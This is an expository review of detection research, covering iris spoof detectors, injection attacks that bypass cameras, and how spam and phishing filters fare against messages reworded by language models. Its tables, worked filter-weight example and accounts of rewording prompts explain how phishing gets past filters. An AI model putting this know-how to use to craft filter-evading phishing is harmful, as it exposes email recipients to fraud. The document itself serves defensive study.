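In *Diff-IrisPAD* (October 2026), Sharma, Yadav and colleagues tested whether a detector of iris attacks could work without attack data. They trained a one-class detector on 28,056 images of real irises. They blurred each image, added noise and reduced its resolution, then trained a diffusion model, a neural network that works in many small steps, to restore the original. In use, the detector degrades and restores each new image in the same way. If the restored image differs too much from the original, the detector classifies the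 original as an attack. The researchers reasoned that a model of real irises would not restore a fake accurately.

They also trained five two-class models on real irises and seven of eight kinds of attack. Two of these models were built on DINO and DINOv2, large models pretrained on general images. The table shows the share of attacks that each approach accepted.

| Attack | Five models trained on the other attacks | Diff-IrisPAD, trained on real irises only |
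|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 72–87% | 1% |
| Textured contact lenses | 96–99% | 82% |
| Images on a screen | 10–41% | 39% |
| Fakes with an added part | 0–13% | 3% |
| Computer-generated irises | 46–60% | 83% |
| Eyes of dead people | 35–62% | 4% |
| Prints and screens combined | 0–7% | 40% |
| Printed irises | 15–44% | 47% |

The two-class models did best on combined prints and screens, probably because their training data still contained prints and screens separately. They did worst on contact lenses and artefacts, which had no such close match among the other attacks. The difficulty of a leave-one-attack-out test therefore depends on which other attacks are in the collection. Pretraining did not help much with contact lenses, and the DINOv2 model still accepted 97% of them.

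Diff-IrisPAD was clearly better only on artefacts and the eyes of dead people. It also rejected 11.2% of real irises, while the other models rejected between 0.5% and 4.9%, so part of its advantage may come from a stricter threshold. Weighting the figures for each attack equally gives an average of the two error rates of 24.3% for Diff-IrisPAD and 19.9% for the DINOv2 model. One advantage of Diff-IrisPAD's one-class approach is that it used a single threshold for every attack and set it without any fakes, while the other models' thresholds changed from one left-out attack to the next.

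Differences between cameras may explain some of the pattern. The images of dead people's eyes came from a collection that had its own cameras and contained no living eyes, so a model of real irises could have rejected them because the pictures looked unfamiliar. Many of the contact lens images came from collections that also supplied real irises recorded with the same cameras, and a lens leaves much of the real eye visible. The detector did best on attacks where camera differences could have helped it, and badly where they could not. Measuring this effect would require images of living and dead eyes recorded with the same camera.

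### Attacks that bypass the sensor

In an injection attack, an attacker inserts a synthetic or recorded image or voice into the data stream, bypassing the sensor. For example, a bank's app may ask a new customer for a short video of their face. An attacker who controls the phone may be able to send the app a prepared video instead of the camera's output. Because the attacker presents nothing to the sensor, this is not a presentation attack in the standards' sense, and tests limited to physical fakes do not cover it.

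A detector trained on physical fakes relies on signs of an object in front of the camera, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the interference pattern of a screen. An injected image need not contain any of these signs. The attacker could even inject a genuine recording of the victim. A one-class detector would not help, because the recording shows a live face. If the detector receives only an exact copy of a genuine recording, nothing in the image can reveal the attack.

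The system then needs evidence about where the data came from. A trusted camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each recording, or the system can ask the user for an unpredictable movement or phrase. Signatures protect the data only after capture, so the system still needs a spoof detector for masks and photographs. Unpredictable requests stop old recordings but may not stop software that synthesises the right response in time.

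Voice researchers have long studied both routes. ASVspoof has separate tasks for "physical access", where an attacker plays a recording to a microphone, and "logical access", where synthetic speech reaches the system directly as audio data, for example over a telephone connection. The training data for the logical-access task therefore resembles injection attacks.

Computer-generated images are the closest equivalent among the iris results. When Sharma and colleagues left these images out of training, the two-class models accepted about half of them, although they had been trained on seven other kinds of attack. Diff-IrisPAD accepted 83%, presumably because the generated irises resembled real ones closely enough for it to restore them. The experiment tested only how the detectors classified the images. An attacker would also have to make an image that matched a particular person's iris and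 get it into the data stream.

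## Spam and phishing filters facing text written by language models, 2022 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to write or reword an email in fluent prose. By then, most of the public mail collections that researchers used to train spam filters were more than ten years old.

### Filters trained on mail from 2000 to 2010

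Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, measured how well such filters work on mail from collections they were not trained on. They trained four filters on each of five public collections, combining naive Bayes or a support vector machine with one of two ways of turning words into numbers. They tested every filter by cross-validation on its own collection, then on the other four. The table gives the share of messages misclassified by naive Bayes with TF-IDF, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in one message but rare in the rest.

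| Training collection | Ling-Spam (2000) | SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | Enron-Spam (2006) | TREC (2007) | CSDMC (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | **0.9%** | 25.5% | 18.2% | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 13.5% | **2.6%** | 24.4% | 24.1% | 11.2% |
| Enron-Spam | 8.0% | 35.7% | **2.5%** | 18.3% | 29.2% |
| TREC | 6.0% | 15.9% | 16.5% | **3.4%** | 14.3% |
| CSDMC | 48.8% | 6.1% | 27.8% | 22.6% | **4.5%** |

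The error rates in bold come from cross-validation and never exceed 4.5%. On other collections the error rate ranged from 6% to 49%, and one of the other filters reached 67%.

The largest error in the table came from a filter trained on mail from 2010 and tested on Ling-Spam, a collection of mail from 2000, so spammers' progress cannot explain it. The filter blocked 56% of the legitimate messages, or about 1,360 of 2,412, but missed only about 50 of the 481 spam messages. Its training mail probably contained nothing like the linguists' messages in Ling-Spam.

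Jáñez-Martino and colleagues also ran all twenty filters on English-language spam that the Spam Archive had received in 2010 and 2018. Twelve caught a smaller share of the 2018 spam than of the 2010 spam. The CSDMC filter in the table had the largest drop, from 82% to 62%. The other eight caught a larger share, which suggests that age was not the only factor.

A support vector machine trained on the TREC collection did best on the 2018 spam, catching 97% of it, but it also blocked 73% of the legitimate messages in Enron-Spam. It caught nearly all the new spam partly because it treated most unfamiliar mail as spam. The archive contains no legitimate messages, so testing on it alone would not have revealed this. The test also left out most of the archive's 2018 spam, because only 18% of it was in English.

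### Why researchers kept using old mail

The review lists filters published between 2018 and 2020, most with accuracies above 90%. Their designers had trained and tested them on mail from 2010 or earlier. New spam was easy to find, since the Spam Archive publishes more every month, but training and testing a filter also requires legitimate mail, which people are reluctant to release. Email providers have plenty of recent mail of both kinds, but according to Jáñez-Martino and colleagues, companies such as Google and Microsoft seldom publish studies of their filters because they do not want to reveal how the filters work.

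High scores on the old collections may also have discouraged researchers from trying more complex classifiers. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues suggest that researchers kept using simple ones partly because these already seemed to perform so well.

Later studies have used newer phishing messages but often still pair them with old legitimate mail, commonly emails from the American energy company Enron from around 2000. A filter trained on this mix can learn to tell new messages from old ones, as in Martins da Cruz and Cormack's experiment.

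### What fluent rewording changes

Many older phishing messages contain misspellings, clumsy grammar and stock phrases about suspended accounts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to grade phishing messages reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, and others generated for the study. The models rated the language as natural in 51% of the reported messages and 99% of one generated set. They found personalisation in 8.6% of the reported messages, compared with 75% to 92% of the generated ones. Language models may favour prose like their own, so the gap in naturalness could be smaller than it looks.

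Rewording affects a filter differently from misspelling. Suppose a linear filter has a constant of −1.0 and weights of +1.8 for "urgent", +1.5 for "suspended", +0.5 for "link" and +0.4 for "account". A message containing all four words scores

−1.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = +3.2

and the filter blocks it. A reworded version says that an upgrade is "available", a word with a weight of −0.2, and keeps only "link" and "account":

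−1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.3

This version passes the filter. Retraining could give the earlier disguised word, "pi11s", a large weight because legitimate mail never contains it. Legitimate mail often contains "available", so the filter can't penalise that word heavily without blocking messages people want. Graham expected disguises to make spam easier to catch, but they do so only when the disguised word is unusual in legitimate mail.

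Rewording by hand takes time, which Dalvi and colleagues modelled as a penalty for each word the spammer changed. A language model can rewrite a whole message for very little money, make each copy different, and personalise it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that personalised messages almost tripled the click rate among 7,700 participants, at minimal cost. The experiment measured how people responded to the messages but did not test whether filters would have stopped them.

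### Reworded phishing sent to Gmail and other filters

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested three filters in everyday use: Gmail's, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. They also trained three simple classifiers on older phishing. The test set contained 600 legitimate and 600 phishing messages from public collections. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced two versions of the phishing messages, rewording only the subject and body. It worked from instructions alone for one version, and for the other it also had three examples of messages rewritten to get past detectors.

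| Filter | Originals missed (of 600) | Missed after rewording from instructions | Missed after rewording with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Gmail's detection rate fell from 98% to 80.5%. (Afane and colleagues report the lower figure as 83%, but their table seems to have two columns swapped.) The commercial filters still did better than naive Bayes and the support vector machine, which each missed about 30% of the phishing reworded with examples.

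On a second collection, of 400 longer messages about money and inheritances, Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 messages reworded from instructions and 51 reworded with examples, so the examples made little difference here. Five language models that the researchers used as detectors also did worse on reworded messages, as the filters had. They missed between 1 and 16 of the 400 originals, and between 33 and 89 of the messages reworded with examples.

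The messages in the first collection were at most 350 characters long, so the filters had little text to analyze. The phishing had also been public for years, and companies may have trained their filters on some of it. If so, part of the increase would come from replacing wording the filters had been trained on rather than from the quality of the new prose. The researchers themselves delivered the messages to Gmail accounts, so Gmail could not consider which servers the original phishers had used.

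Retraining helped, as it had against good word insertion. When Afane and colleagues added model-written messages to the training data, the three simple classifiers' accuracy on reworded phishing rose by between 10% and 13%, to 94.4% for the support vector machine. The new training messages were reworded in the same ways as the test messages, so the result supports the explanation that the classifiers had lacked such examples, but it doesn't show that they would recognise phishing reworded in other ways.

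### A better result with the same kind of training data

Another experiment seems to contradict this one. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, describe a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that learned only from older phishing and harmless mail. On a collection with 333 model-written phishing messages, it reached an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really are phishing:

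F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some of the contradiction disappears when both experiments are compared on the same measure. Gmail caught 483 of the messages reworded with examples and wrongly flagged 27 legitimate ones, which gives a precision of 94.7%, a recall of 80.5% and an F1 of 87%. On the messages reworded from instructions, its F1 was 94%, higher than Nahmias and colleagues' detector achieved. F1 depends on the mix of messages in the test, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

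The three word-based classifiers had F1 scores of only 78% to 83% on the messages reworded with examples, and their choice of features probably explains part of their disadvantage. Nahmias and colleagues had several language models answer questions about each message, based on the principles of persuasion that swindlers use, and trained a classifier on the answers rather than directly on the words. A message that presses the reader to act may get similar answers however it is worded.

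Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) compare features more directly in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They trained five kinds of classifier on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on 88 messages written by ChatGPT and Llama. The classifiers caught between 67% and 85% of the messages with TF-IDF weights for 100 words and phrases, and between 93% and 100% with Word2Vec. Word2Vec represents each word by a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so replacing one with another changes the features less than it would with TF-IDF. The training and test messages were the same for both kinds of features, so the features must account for the difference.

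The 88 messages were probably easier to detect than those in Afane and colleagues' test. Kulal and colleagues had generated about 300 and kept only the 88 that looked enough like phishing, while Afane and colleagues instructed their model to remove the features that detectors rely on, including urgency. Such rewording could also change the answers to the persuasion questions that Nahmias and colleagues' detector uses, so the detector might do less well on reworded messages than it did on the 333.

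### When the errors fall on legitimate mail

Kulal and colleagues' 88 messages were all phishing, so the test could not measure false alarms. Eskandarian and colleagues included legitimate mail when they trained detectors on human-written messages and tested them on model-written phishing. Their detectors were LSTMs, neural networks that read a message word by word, and the final version was also trained to imitate a larger pretrained model. The table compares the detectors' results on human-written messages with their results on the generated collection. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

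| Detector, trained on human-written mail | Phishing missed, human-written | Phishing missed, model-written | Legitimate mail blocked, human-written test | Legitimate mail blocked, generated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM reading in one direction | 16% | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 11% | 3% | 9% | 39% |
| Final version | 3% | 2% | 2% | 18% |

All three detectors missed a smaller share of the model-written phishing than of the human-written phishing. Their overall accuracy still fell because they blocked far more legitimate messages. The generated collection contains both phishing and legitimate messages written by models, and the detectors may have confused the two because their styles are similar. If so, a filter trained on old mail could start blocking ordinary messages that people had polished with a language model.

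Pretraining reduced the drop in overall accuracy on generated mail but did not eliminate it. Six pretrained models each had an accuracy of about 99% when trained and tested on human-written mail, and between 87% and 93% on the generated collection. These figures combine missed phishing and false alarms.

When trained only on model-written phishing, the bidirectional LSTM caught just 51% of human-written phishing. It caught 90% of all phishing when trained and tested on a mixture of both kinds. The final version classified 97% of the mixture correctly. Many of the generated messages are rewordings of human-written ones, so a random split may have put a message in the training set and its rewording in the test set, which would make the 97% figure too high.

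False alarms also explain most of the decline when Kulal and colleagues tested phishing detectors on later messages. Their best classifier had an F1 of 99.5% on held-out messages from the same period as its training data. F1 fell to 84.4% on phishing from 2015 to 2024 and Enron mail from 2001 and 2002, slightly later than the Enron mail in the training set. The share of phishing missed rose from 0.6% to 6.9%, and by calculation the share of legitimate mail blocked rose from about 0.1% to 5.5%. On the later messages, the classifier missed about 310 phishing messages and blocked about 1,240 legitimate ones.

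The legitimate messages came from the same company as those in the training set and were at most about a year newer. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 may have changed what its employees wrote about. A reader who saw only the fall in F1 could easily attribute it to more sophisticated phishing.

Larger drops have occurred in other tests. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) report in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* that classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on E-PhishLLM, a collection in which language models wrote both the phishing and the legitimate mail. Both classes therefore differed from the training data, as in Eskandarian and colleagues' experiment.

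### How much malicious mail language models write

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated how much of the malicious mail in Barracuda's data came from language models. According to Columbia University, by April 2025 language models wrote at least about 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Both shares had risen since the release of ChatGPT.

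The estimates depend on programs that guess whether a model wrote a text. To measure how often the detector was wrong, the researchers ran it on mail sent before November 2022, which they assumed people had written, as Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains. If a detector flags a share f of all messages, and a share e of human-written ones, then the share written by models is at least

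(f − e) / (1 − e)

For instance, if a detector flags 52% of spam and 2% of human-written messages, at least 51% of the spam is model-written ((0.52 − 0.02) / 0.98). The true share is higher if the detector misses some model-written messages.

This calculation assumes that the detector wrongly flags human-written mail as often in 2025 as it did before November 2022. People may have changed how they write since then, perhaps by imitating the model-written prose they now read. A modest increase in false alarms would matter little for an estimate of 51% but more for one of 14%. If the detector flags 16% of messages, a false-alarm rate of 2% gives an estimate of 14%, while a rate of 5% gives less than 12%.

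The figures come from one company's data and include only messages recognised as malicious. They probably omit phishing that deceives both the filter and the recipient, so the most convincing model-written messages may be underrepresented.

Such estimates also raise doubts about whether people wrote all the "human-written" messages in recent experiments, because collections of phishing do not record who or what wrote each message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* acknowledges that some of its reported phishing from 2023 onwards may be model-written. Eskandarian and colleagues took much of their human-written phishing from a collection released in December 2024, which may also contain model-written messages.

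Recognising model-written text would not be enough to recognise phishing, because legitimate senders also use language models. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* studied 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style reached 96% accuracy, according to Teesside University, which lists the small sample and the use of a single model among the limitations. Signs of urgency and complex sentences were important to the classifier, but Afane and colleagues had deliberately removed urgency in their rewording.

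### Simple tricks and simulated attacks

The measurements suggest that attackers have used language models less ambitiously than researchers have. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author, Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use the models to reduce typing errors and improve grammar, not to change their strategy. Hao's team also found attackers producing several versions of the same message. These variations could help a message get past a filter that looks for repeated text, even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter's weights.

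Spammers have also kept using older tricks. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues found spam from 2020 that contained text hidden from the reader, a method Graham-Cumming had listed in 2003. Apruzzese and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is typical. They examined phishing that had evaded a deployed detector and found simple tricks rather than the elaborate calculations common in research on attacks against machine learning.

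Kulal and colleagues' simulated attacks are closer to the research tradition. Their program had full access to the classifier and altered characters in a phishing message until the classifier accepted it. As a defence, they corrected spellings and separated run-together words before classifying a message. In one attack on a neural network trained without these steps, 318 altered messages got through, and 260 of them still did when the network classified them again after basic cleaning. The same attack on a network trained with the extra steps got 412 messages through at first, but only 46 after correction.

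The attacking program did not take the spelling correction into account, so a better-informed attacker might find changes that survive it. The correction also does not help against fluent text, which has no misspellings to correct. On the later phishing and Enron mail, the extra steps lowered the best classifier's F1 from 86.6% to 84.4%. Correcting "V1agra" to "Viagra" restores a suspicious word but discards the misspelling, which Graham had found to be even stronger evidence of spam.

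If most attackers use simple methods, a worst-case simulation will overstate how often a filter fails. A designer might then do better to start with common tricks, such as hidden text and simple rewording, before defending against an attacker who knows every weight in the model. But past attacks reflect what was cheap at the time. Extensive rewriting was expensive when Dalvi and colleagues modelled the spammer's costs in 2004, and it no longer is. Samples of known attacks also favour crude ones, because those are easier to notice.

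### Evidence other than the text

A mail provider can also consider who sent a message, which servers it passed through and where its links lead. Using a language model to improve the text of a message doesn't give a newly registered domain a long record of legitimate mail. In one of the mailboxes that Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested, filtering on headers alone worked almost as well as filtering on whole messages.

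Two standards help a provider check the sender. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. Together they make it harder to send mail that appears to come from a bank's domain, although Kulal and colleagues note that attackers exploit weaknesses in both. Both checks establish only which domain sent a message, so a phisher can pass them by registering a similar-looking domain and setting them up correctly, or by sending mail from a hijacked account.

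Toth and colleagues tested whether this kind of information helps language models recognise phishing. They generated variants of 3,300 emails, for a total of 23,100 messages. Two models classified each message as phishing, spam or valid, first from the subject and body alone, and then with the sender, links and attachment names as well. With the extra information, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 13 phishing messages as valid, down from 33, and 215 valid messages as phishing, down from 398. Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled 882 phishing messages as valid, down from 1,190.

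The improvement may be larger than it would be on real mail. A language model had invented many of the links and attachment names. Its rules required invented or look-alike domains in phishing variants but allowed real company domains in valid ones, so the two classifiers could benefit from a pattern that the researchers had built in. A real phisher might instead link to a page on a reputable file-sharing site.

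Providers publish little about how much their filters depend on such evidence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) states that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is compatible with the much lower rate that Afane and colleagues measured on reworded phishing. If carefully reworded messages made up 1 in 1,000 of all malicious mail and Gmail missed 20% of them, those misses would lower the overall rate by 0.02 percentage points. An overall rate mostly reflects how a filter handles common attacks, so it is a poor measure of how the filter handles new or rare ones.

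Filters that rely on links become less accurate over time too. Fernando and Komninos also tested their 2016 model on data from 2024. It detected 56.9% of the phishing links, about the same share as for 2019. Because the model used only web addresses, fluent prose cannot explain the drop from its cross-validation score, and most of that drop had appeared before ChatGPT existed.

Fernando and Komninos then added a correction for drift. Their program measures how far each link's address lies from known phishing and known harmless addresses, and combines this distance with the classifier's confidence. If the address is closer to the opposite class, the program reverses the classifier's decision. The correction raised the share of phishing links detected to between 74% and 75% for all three later years. For 2024, it also cut false alarms from 19.3% to 10.3%.
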